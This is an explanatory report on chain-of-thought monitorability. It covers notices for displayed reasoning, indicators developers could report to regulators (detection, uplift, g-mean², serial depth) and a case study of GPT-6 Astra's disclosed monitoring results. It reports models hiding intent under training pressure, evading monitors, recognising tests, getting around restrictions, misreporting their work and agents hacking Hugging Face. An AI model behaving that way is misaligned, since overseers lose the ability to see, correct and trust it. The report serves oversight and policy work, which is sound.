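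Links to sources can also help by making checking easier, but the sources have to be good. Participants told Kim and colleagues that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, yet an earlier evaluation cited in the paper found that AI search engines often give inaccurate sources and make unsupported statements. Zhou and colleagues also cite research on designs that make people think for themselves before they accept the AI's advice. These designs can reduce overreliance, but the effect varies with the task and the user and isn't guaranteed. Chen's hiring managers all decided alone first, and the reasoning still swayed them.

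### Drafting the notice

A developer can draft a notice in five steps.

1. **Identify the text.** Say whether it is the raw chain, a summary or a self-explanation, and who or what wrote it. If the product shows a summary from a second model, the notice shouldn't call it the model's reasoning.

2. **Say what the text can't show, in terms of the reader's own question.** Few people know what "unfaithful" means here. "This may leave out something that changed the answer, such as a guess you made in your question" describes the same problem in words a patient can use.

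3. **Report what was measured, on the text the user sees.** Counts are easier to follow than rates: "a hint changed 200 answers, and the summary mentioned it in 60 of them." If the developer has measured how often the text convinces people of right and of wrong answers, it should give both figures, because one alone doesn't reveal which case the reader is in.

4. **Name the tasks, the model version and the date.** Results for questions about common medicines don't cover rare diseases, and results for last spring's model may not hold for this one. If users often ask about something the developer hasn't tested, the notice should say so.

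5. **Tell the reader what to do instead.** The action has to be possible for someone who knows little about AI and may know little about the subject. "Check important information" leaves out where and how. "Compare the dose with the leaflet in the packet" includes both.

The on-screen version of the notice should put the action first. Most of Kim's participants didn't click the sources, and probably even fewer people would click a link to test results. Anything the reader must know should therefore appear next to the reasoning, while the sample sizes and methods can go behind the link.

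### General and per-answer notices

A general notice appears in the same words under every answer. It suits facts that don't change, such as who wrote the summary, and takes little work to maintain, but people learn to ignore this kind of notice.

A per-answer notice appears only when a particular answer calls for it, which might be when the question is about a dose, a claim has no source, or a second run of the model gave a different answer. Using disagreement between runs as a trigger has some support from Kim and colleagues, whose participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Using topic is more speculative, since none of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared topics. Faithfulness would be a poor trigger because current tests are bad at identifying individual unfaithful chains of reasoning.

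The trust calculation also shows whether a trigger is worth using. Suppose a flag appears on 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones from the model that is right 80% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, 80 wrong ones and 80 right ones would be flagged, so a flagged answer has a 50% chance of being right, compared with 86% for an unflagged one. If the flag appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, people would only learn to ignore flags.

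Users may treat every unflagged answer as safe, although in this example about one in seven is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking individual words increased agreement, possibly because readers took the unmarked words as confirmed. A sensible compromise is to keep a short general notice in place and flag only the answers where checking matters most.

### What to call the text

Many products put displayed reasoning under the heading "Thinking". In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how such a display affects people's impression of a chatbot. Participants asked for help with a habit or a difficult feeling, and some saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the reply. The pane's text expressed an aim to give expert guidance in one version and an aim to be supportive in another. The researchers used the same prompting for the advice itself in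 every group.

The expert version made the chatbot seem more competent and trustworthy, and the supportive version made it seem warmer. Participants who saw no thinking described the chatbot as unengaging. The panes contained statements of good intentions but no reasoning about the problem, so they gave people no grounds for thinking the advice was better.

The comparison was between a pane and no pane, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "thinking". Cox and colleagues cite two related studies that come a little closer to testing wording. In one, changing only the metaphor used to describe a chatbot changed how people rated it and whether they wanted to use it. In the other, a brain icon together with statements beginning "I believe" made people feel that the system had behaved as they expected. There is therefore only suggestive evidence that a neutral label would reduce overtrust.

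Accuracy is a better argument for changing the label. "Thinking" suggests that the user is watching the process itself, which is false for a summary and unproven for a raw chain. "Reasoning" has much the same problem. More accurate labels would be "Text the model wrote before answering" for a raw chain, "AI-written summary of the model's working" for a summary, and "Explanation written with the answer" for a self-explanation. These are longer and duller, but a company could easily adopt them and test them against "Thinking" on its own users.

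### Rewriting a weak notice

The following example is invented, including its test results. A company offers the public a tool that answers questions about medicines. It shows a reasoning summary under the heading "Thinking", with this notice:

> See how our AI reached its answer. AI can make mistakes. Please check important information.

The first sentence makes a claim that no current test supports, and it encourages readers to trust the answer because it comes with reasoning. The second is true of every answer. The third doesn't specify what to check or where. AI companies have been dropping even warnings like this from medical answers, as O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, but restoring the old wording would achieve little.

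Suppose the company has tested its summaries and found the less favourable case from the calculation. It could replace the heading and the notice with this:

> **AI-written summary of the model's working**
>
> **Before you start, stop or change a medicine, ask a pharmacist or doctor.** Tell them about any allergies, conditions or other medicines you didn't mention here.
>
> A second AI wrote this summary. It may leave out something that changed the answer, such as a guess you made in your question.
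>
> A convincing summary is little reason to trust the answer. In our tests, people without medical training found the summary convincing for 95 of every 100 right answers and 90 of every 100 wrong ones.
>
> *Tested in October 2026 on 1,000 questions about common medicines for adults. Not tested for children or pregnancy. How we tested*

When the answer includes a dose, the tool would add one more line directly beneath the figure:

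> Compare this dose with the leaflet in your packet. If they differ, follow the leaflet and call your pharmacist.

The company asks patients to mention allergies and other medicines because people in the hiring experiment gave too little weight to what only they knew. It left its cue-test score behind the link because the sentence about guesses already covers most of what a patient could do with the score. If only 40 of every 100 wrong answers in the tests had come with convincing summaries, the company should instead say that a convincing summary is some evidence for the answer and that an unconvincing one is a strong reason to doubt it.

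The new notice is much longer than the old one, and some people won't read past the bold sentence. The company should therefore test it before release by showing the old notice to one group of users and the new notice to another. It should count how often people accept right answers separately from how often they accept wrong ones, because otherwise a notice that made people reject everything would look like a success. Detecting a fall from 54% to 44% in the share of wrong answers accepted takes about 390 judgements of wrong answers in each group, and more if each person judges several. The company should then repeat the count with people who have used the tool for a month, because many will have stopped reading the notice by then.

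## What to report to regulators and outside evaluators

A regulator judging a developer's oversight of a model needs to know how often a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches harmful behaviour, and whether it will do as well on the next model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, so the monitor may do worse on the next model.

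Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for developers to publish every quarter or with each new model. They expect a public record to make any decline in monitorability visible and embarrassing, and to reassure each company that its rivals bear the same burdens. They concede that embarrassment may not be enough, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway.

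### Five conditions and five indicators

Monitoring is useful only if five conditions hold, and each depends on the ones before it. The table gives the indicator for each condition and its score out of 25.

| Condition | Indicator | What the developer provides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Outside access and architecture details | Raw chains and relevant facts about the network's design, for qualified outsiders | Access 22, architecture 17 |
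| People can read the chain | Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, by type of task | 18 |
| The chain reflects the computation | Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test | Paraphrasing 20, cue tests 19, altering or removing steps 19 |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | Share of harmful runs that evade the monitor | 19 |
| The monitor does better with the chain than without it | Uplift | Monitor's results from actions alone, the chain alone, and both | 16 |

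When several indicators worsen together, the earliest of them in the table shows where monitoring first broke down. For example, if a new model did most of its reasoning internally, its chains of thought might become less faithful and its monitor less accurate, but the architecture would be the underlying cause.

Access to raw chains comes first because outsiders can't recalculate the other scores without them. Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Competitors could use published chains to train their own models, and chains sometimes contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that publication could push developers to sanitise the text. The Forum is an industry body, so it has an interest in this conclusion,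 but the concern is reasonable.

An AI grader calibrated against human ratings scores the naturalness of reasoning chains from tasks that the model solved. The average score can obscure the chains that matter most. If 95% of chains score 4 and 5% score 0, the average is 3.8, which looks excellent even though one chain in twenty is unintelligible. A developer should publish the share of chains at each score and include chains from failed tasks.

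Developers should report faithfulness results from before and after post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. A drop would suggest that post-training made the chain of thought less faithful.

### How 21 candidates became five indicators

Davies and Bearman collected 21 candidates from research papers and developers' own reports. Each candidate received 1 to 5 points on five criteria:

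- **Informativeness:** how much the measure reveals about monitorability.
- **Technology readiness:** whether a validated way to measure it exists.
- **External verifiability:** whether an outsider can check the result without trusting the developer.
- **Developer tractability:** how easily the developer can collect and report it.
- **Implementation feasibility:** how likely developers are to agree, given their trade secrets and existing reports.

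They then chose the best candidate for each condition rather than the five highest scores overall. They therefore included uplift, which scored 16 points, but left out a measure that scored 18, a count of real incidents in which a model got past its monitor. For two conditions, the top candidates tied, and they picked the more direct measure. Naturalness tied with how much of its reasoning the model writes down, and uplift tied with the computing power used per reasoning token.

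They made exceptions for two conditions. Faithfulness needs several tests because no single test catches every kind of failure. Access needs to come with architecture details because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less. In an earlier version from July 2026, Davies and Oliver Guest asked for access but not for architecture details.

The scores are less precise than they look, and Davies and Bearman call the rankings indicative. One author assigned the scores and another reviewed them, so there is no independent set to compare them with. The rubric defines only 1 and 5, so the points in between are a matter of judgement. About ten outside researchers commented, but they saw only the top-scoring candidates, so they were less likely to notice one that had scored too low.

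Detection and real incidents are only one point apart, too small a gap to justify leaving incidents out. Incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Davies and Bearman consider incidents the most direct evidence of failure and point to precedents in aviation and nuclear power, but they expect developers to resist. A regulator with legal powers has less reason to give way to that resistance.

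Informativeness also makes up only a fifth of the total score. The other four criteria concern how practical a measure is to produce, check or adopt, so a low total doesn't mean a regulator would learn little from the measure.

### Detection, uplift and g-mean²

To measure detection, a tester needs runs in which the right verdict is known. Guan, Wang and colleagues describe three ways to get them in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 paper behind OpenAI's tests. The tester can change the prompt, as in a cue test, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. The tester can set a mathematics problem that has only a few possible routes to the answer and look for one of them in the chain. Or the tester can set an impossible coding task. If the model's code still passes the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect the cheating.

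Detection alone rewards a monitor that flags everything. OpenAI therefore reports a measure called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the behaviour that the monitor does not flag. The monitor's score is TPR × TNR. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor that flags runs at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25.

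The more familiar F1 score combines the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 changes with the proportion of runs that are harmful, so a model could appear harder to monitor merely because it had become better behaved. For a monitor with a TPR and a TNR of 99%, F1 is 0.99 if half of all runs are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, half of the monitor's flags are false alarms and its F1 falls to 0.66, although the monitor is no worse. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

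*Uplift* is how much better a monitor does when given the model's chain of thought as well as its actions (tool calls and final answers). In Guan and colleagues' tests, even monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only the actions, and monitors given both generally did best.

All these figures depend on the monitor and on the model's settings. Guan and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer that tests a model at high reasoning effort but sells it at low effort will therefore usually overstate how easily the model can be monitored in use. The developer needs to report the monitor and the effort setting, and to include results for the settings that customers use.

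### An invented example

Suppose a developer collects 100 harmful runs from one model and 100 from its successor. The same monitor judges each run twice, first from the actions alone and then from the actions and the chain of thought together.

| | First model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught from actions alone | 60 | 70 |
| Caught with the chain added | 85 | 78 |
| Missed with the chain added | 15 | 22 |
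| Uplift | 25 points | 8 points |

The developer could truthfully announce that detection from actions alone rose from 60% to 70%, without mentioning that the monitor with full access got worse. It could also announce that the monitor with full access catches 78% of harmful runs, without mentioning that it used to catch 85% or that the chain of thought now adds little. A small uplift isn't always bad, though the fall in uplift looks like the most worrying figure. If detection were 90% from actions alone and 95% with full access, the uplift would be only 5 points, but far fewer harmful runs would get through.

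Uplift fell partly because checking the actions alone now misses only 30 runs instead of 40, which leaves fewer to catch by adding the chain. For the first model, adding the chain caught 25 of the 40, or 63%. At that rate, it would have caught about 19 of the 30, bringing the total to 89, but it caught only 8 of the 30. The chain has therefore probably become less useful, unless those 30 runs were unusually hard to catch.

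Even the uplift of 8 is a net figure. It could mean 8 new catches, or 20 new catches and 12 lost ones, which would be much more alarming. Catches can be lost when a persuasive chain leads a monitor to reverse a correct verdict, much as the false argument about null characters misled OpenAI's monitors. The developer should therefore report gains and losses separately. For a similar reason, Davies and Bearman want the tests to include a scenario with biased reasoning in the chain.

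Sample size also matters. With 100 runs per model, the 95% interval for the change in detection ranges from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 4, so the model may be no harder to monitor than before. The evidence for a fall in uplift is stronger. If adding the chain never made the monitor miss something it would otherwise have caught, the interval for that fall is about 7 to 27 points.

The table also omits false alarms. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of the next model's harmless runs. Its g-mean², the detection rate times the share of harmless runs it doesn't flag, is then 0.78 × 0.99 = 0.77. The developer could bring detection back up to 85% by making the monitor flag runs more readily, but this might raise the false alarm rate to 15%. The detection rate would then match the first model's, but g-mean² would fall to 0.72.

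A single g-mean² figure isn't enough either. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful runs and flags 22% of harmless ones also scores 0.77. In a million runs, of which 100 are harmful, it would raise about 220,000 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate. Few companies could properly investigate that many. Regulators therefore need the share of harmful runs caught, the share of harmless runs flagged, the expected number of flags, and how many of those flags someone reviews.

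Finally, a monitor's test score applies only to the runs it sees. If a monitor catches 85% of the harmful runs it reads but reads only 60% of the traffic, it will catch about half of all harmful runs. After a 2026 hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Davies and Bearman leave coverage out of their framework, though they want developers to disclose material differences between the tested monitor and the one in use.

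### Whether to report causes

The five indicators mostly measure effects, such as how many harmful runs the monitor misses. Developers could also report causes. The most contested cause is training pressure on the chain of thought, which arises when training rewards or penalises its content.

OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that models penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide their intent. A chain of thought without suspicious passages is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour if training penalised such passages. An evaluator who doesn't know about the penalty could easily trust it too much.

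Davies and Bearman gave training pressure the full 5 points for informativeness but only 1 for external verifiability, and 12 overall. Outsiders can test a finished model but can't watch its training, and developers guard their training methods closely. Davies and Bearman conclude that effects make better disclosures than training pressure because effects are easier to report and check, and more directly relevant to how monitorable a model is now.

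A useful disclosure would describe each reward that depended on the model's chain of thought, what the reward was for, and how much of the training used it. A yes-or-no answer about whether a company "trains on the chain" would give regulators little information, because it can cover rewards with different purposes. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates rewards that depend only on the final output, such as passing a software test, from rewards that depend only on the chain's text, such as a penalty when a monitor flags the reasoning. By that definition, a penalty for long chains is in the same category as the monitor's penalty, even though it may be meant to save money. Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the possible threats to monitorability.

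In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they trained against their models' chain of thought. Anthropic's silence stood out because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise thorough. OpenAI did better, in Greenblatt's view, but gave only general assurances. For example, it told METR that GPT-5 had been under no "direct training pressure" to hide misaligned reasoning. A reader could take this as the much broader claim that nothing in training affected the chain of thought.

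The complaint about Anthropic soon became outdated because the company addressed the question in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the card for Claude Opus 4.5 didn't repeat the statement, so readers couldn't tell whether the practice had changed or only the document. The complaint about vague assurances remains more relevant. Davies and Bearman noted in their November 2026 scoring that no standard format exists for disclosing whether human or AI feedback trained the chain of thought.

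OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain contains, as proxies for monitorability. Base models that predict text more accurately do better without a chain, and so do models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

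A year earlier, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale they tested. The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to control its chain of thought without using that ability to mislead a monitor. A regulator cannot learn from either result how a developer trained a particular model.

Greenblatt suggested a compromise in which companies worried about trade secrets would describe their training to an independent evaluator such as METR, which would publish its conclusions. This seems better than leaving causes out. An embedded evaluator could interview staff and perhaps inspect the reward code, neither of which an outsider can do. Comparing faithfulness before and after post-training would be a useful supplement because it can reveal harm without disclosing the training method, but it may miss a model that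 has learned to hide things the tests don't cover.

### Opaque serial depth

Architecture is another cause, and researchers can measure it by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform between readable points. To calculate this depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers, then count the steps in the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before it. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because both pairs can be added at once before their sums are added.

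In their small example, a network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function. That takes 2 steps.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). That takes 4 steps.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the results (2 steps). That takes 3 steps.

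The total depth is at most 9. This figure is an upper bound because the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and finding that circuit for a large network is probably intractable. A developer can instead write down any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function and report its depth.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

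$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 D\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Running the same layers twice before each token would double the depth to 10,320, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would raise it to more than 5 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000, so a switch to extended latent reasoning would be easy to notice.

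Smaller differences in depth need more careful interpretation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because of long sequences of tiny calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their measure, not a cause for concern. The measure can also miss a switch from text to internal states in communication between models that already reason at length internally. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability unclear, though public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture. Independently verifying the model's depth would narrow down the explanation.

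### Two proposals from September 2026

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by Greenblatt, Westover and Finnveden, recommends that companies publish verified information about depth, share their evidence on monitorability with outside experts, and adopt a public policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning.

Depth reports would cover every general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes a company may never release. Davies and Bearman's indicators fit into system cards, so regulators might first see them when a model is ready to launch. Redwood's approach could reveal a problem while changing course is still relatively easy. A company can also calculate depth before training begins, whereas detection and uplift require a working model.

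To protect trade secrets, a company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated in the same way. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough for an outside evaluator to check the figure without seeing the architecture. Keeping the architecture private makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but interviews are weaker evidence than the design itself, particularly if only a few people know all of it.

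Redwood offers another measure for companies that don't want to rely on depth. They could compare how much a new architecture improves a model's abilities without a chain of thought with how much it improves the model's abilities overall. A disproportionate gain without a chain of thought would be a warning sign. A company would learn more about what the model can do from this test than from depth, but it has to train the model first.

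Companies would ideally run stress tests of monitorability and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check the companies' descriptions, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Redwood suggests a review about every six months. Each company's public policy would state which architectures cause concern, what evidence would show that one of them was safe to monitor, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance.

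In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for more than reporting. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want better measurement, closer scrutiny of training practices, and developer commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures. Under their proposal, a developer that moved away from the chain of thought would have to show that monitorability had not declined. The Frontier Model Forum is milder, advising developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought, all else equal, until tools for inspecting networks offer similar insight.

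The proposals also differ in how much freedom they give developers. Davies and Bearman specify what to report but not which test to use, so that methods can improve and companies have no fixed test to game. As a result, two companies' scores may not be comparable, a problem they found in their own audit of three developers. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a small common set of tests alongside each developer's own, and by changing that set regularly.

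Shah and Dragan's requirement that developers show no meaningful decline would take much more data to meet than a duty to report. In the invented example, a developer with a duty to report could publish the detection rates, 85% and 78%, and let readers draw their own conclusions. Under Shah and Dragan's requirement, 100 runs would be too few even if detection had stayed at 85%. To rule out a fall of more than 5 percentage points, the developer would need about 630 harmful runs from each model for just an 80% chance of passing a standard statistical test. A well-behaved model might not produce that many, as OpenAI found when its model mostly stopped sandbagging.

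## What developers reported in 2026, and who could check it

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from the same day, lists this among the seven most important things to know about the model's safety. The result is easier to believe because a company has little to gain from publishing it about a new product. But outsiders could check only parts of the result, and the cause of the decrease is still in dispute.

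### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests on both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored the monitors by g-mean², which combines harmful runs caught with harmless runs not flagged.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most chain lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
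| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most output lengths |

The gap in the first row comes mostly from Astra's shorter chains, more of which are empty or nearly empty, leaving the monitor less text to analyze. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. However, customers choose a level of reasoning effort, not a chain length. At medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

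On two tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. One used health questions to check whether a patient's opinion influenced the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. Young found nearly the opposite pattern in open-weight models, whose thinking text usually mentioned hints that their answers left out. Advice about where to look for an influence in one model may therefore not apply to the next.

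OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control its chain of thought, for example by telling it to reason only in lowercase letters. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official had a certain nickname and told it to think about anything except that question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer, so its chain of thought doesn't show how it reached that answer. The UK's AISI ran its own tests of Astra's control over its chain of thought, and of how much mathematics it can do without writing anything.

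| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its chain (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its chain | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of competition problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows show how much a score depends on the test. The two models differ in the same direction in both rows, but a reader who compared OpenAI's figure for Astra with AISI's figure for Sol would conclude that the models were fairly close.

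The last row is the most striking, because the trend Ward and colleagues calculated would not have reached about 25 minutes until 2030. Their tests covered many more subjects, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Even if Astra's true figure were half as large, it would still be about four times Sol's.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when tests pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, raises the same objection as Korbak and colleagues, that a model could write down only the harmless parts of a harmful plan, and OpenAI's tests don't rule this out.

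The disclosure's section on monitorability doesn't describe Astra's architecture and mentions architectural changes only to say that they probably didn't cause the increase in control. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't specify the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a future model had crossed it.

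### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's stated reason is that Astra behaves better than Sol, so there should be less for a monitor to catch. The company reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff on each model and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

The weakness of this comparison is that the monitor judged the model's chain of thought, which had become less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI had just reported a decline in the kind of monitoring it was relying on here. If Astra's serious misbehaviour were actually as common as Sol's, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be only 47% of its rate for Sol (34/73). That would be a large drop, and some tests based on the models' actions also found that Astra behaved better. In simulated office work, for example, Sol tried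 to get around a warning or restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

Those tests have a different problem because Astra often recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found statements to that effect in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The case for releasing Astra is plausible but weaker than the halved number of flags suggests.

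OpenAI has since revised the card, and a log at the top gives the date of each change. On 9 September it added that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same day, it rewrote a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, to stress that OpenAI can count this only when the model writes it down. It later corrected some health scores and added appendices on related products. None of the log's six entries, the last from 29 September, concerns the monitorability results.

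### What OpenAI has said about latent reasoning

In the week of the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains that such a model runs text through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. This can save 50% to 90% of the computing power. OpenAI, AISI and Apollo all read Astra's chains of thought, so Kahn's statement that such a model produces no readable text except its final answer can't be true of Astra.

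OpenAI's own statements are narrower than the press reports:

- Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".
- In the same post, Pachocki wrote that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".
- In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not what gave Astra more control over its chain.
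- Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, called it a "false belief" that the company uses "neuralese" models, which rely on latent reasoning.

None of these statements confirms or denies that Astra loops some of its layers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* also notes that Pachocki called the reporting "confused" without denying the use of recurrent depth. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique, which would be confirmation, but the remarks quoted in the article don't confirm it.

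The statement about depth is compatible with some looping, since running every layer twice would only double the depth that Sheffield and colleagues measure. It does rule out latent reasoning long enough to make a written chain unnecessary. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI attributes this mainly to more capable models, and Pachocki gives three reasons. First, OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the content of the chain of thought, but models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do much more without writing out their reasoning.

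*Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether this explains such a large drop. Based on Astra's general ability, its author would have expected the model to manage five to nine minutes of unwritten mathematics, far less than 30.9. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their chains of thought, but Astra's control increased during that training. Both suggest that something else changed, though they don't show what. If OpenAI is right, the outlook is worse, because a company can reverse a bad design decision more easily than it can stop its models from becoming more capable.

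### Press coverage and the senators' letters

Critics were first alarmed by the reported architecture, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics softened their view after Pachocki's post. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the clarification "great news" but urged companies to go no further in that direction.

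After the system card came out, attention moved to what OpenAI had measured. Semafor quoted Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and had then agreed on what should happen next.

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the letter concerns OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face that summer and a New York Times report that the company gave outside investigators data on only one week of the episode. Two of its seven questions are about Astra. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had assessed the effect of "recurrent depth" on oversight, and why it had deployed a model that it knew was better at evading accountability. He requested answers by 24 September.

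The letter goes beyond the evidence in two places. It repeats reports that Astra is more prone to deception, but in OpenAI's coding tests Astra misreported its own work about a quarter as often as Sol did. It also suggests that OpenAI made technical changes for performance and profit, knowing that they could harm public safety. OpenAI denies that architecture caused the decline, and outsiders cannot determine whether it did.

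Senator Chris Van Hollen also pressed Altman about "alarming new AI model claims" and called for a risk assessment, according to the title of a press release that Davies and Bearman cite.

### How much the criticism changed

OpenAI published the unfavourable results on the day it released Astra, so criticism of them could not have affected the decision to release it. Public pressure could affect such a decision only if a company published its results earlier, or expected criticism and acted on it in advance. OpenAI may well have expected criticism, but it still released Astra.

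The criticism seems to have produced information. Pachocki gave the figure for depth about four hours after The Information's story, and Kahn reports a promise of more detail. OpenAI's additions to the card on 9 September may also have been a response, although that isn't stated in the log. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the company was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations. These steps are useful, but they don't make Astra easier to monitor.

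Reputational pressure can also discourage candour. OpenAI ran many tests, published bad results in detail and drew questions from a senator who quoted the company's own staff. A company that had run fewer tests would have given its critics less to quote. Pressure works best when every company has to report the same things, because then none can avoid criticism by measuring less.

Dean Ball of OpenAI said that people in the dispute over recurrent depth were arguing about technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. Ball compared this to arguing about companies' finances without audited accounts.

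### What Anthropic and Google reported

Anthropic and Google also reported, in milder terms, that monitoring was getting harder. The table relies on Davies and Bearman's reading of the companies' documents up to mid-October 2026. The entries for Anthropic come from its cards for several Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) and Sonnet 5.5 (28 September). The entries for Google come mainly from its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

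| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, recent Claude models | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitorability overall | Substantial decrease | Concerns, especially about the Mythos models | "More challenging" than for past models |
| Control over the chain | Much higher than Sol's | Slightly higher for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos Preview, with the most effective prompt | No higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's for chains of the same length |
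| Faithfulness | Lower in some tests | Some unfaithful reasoning in every model, less in more powerful ones | No regular results in its safety reports |
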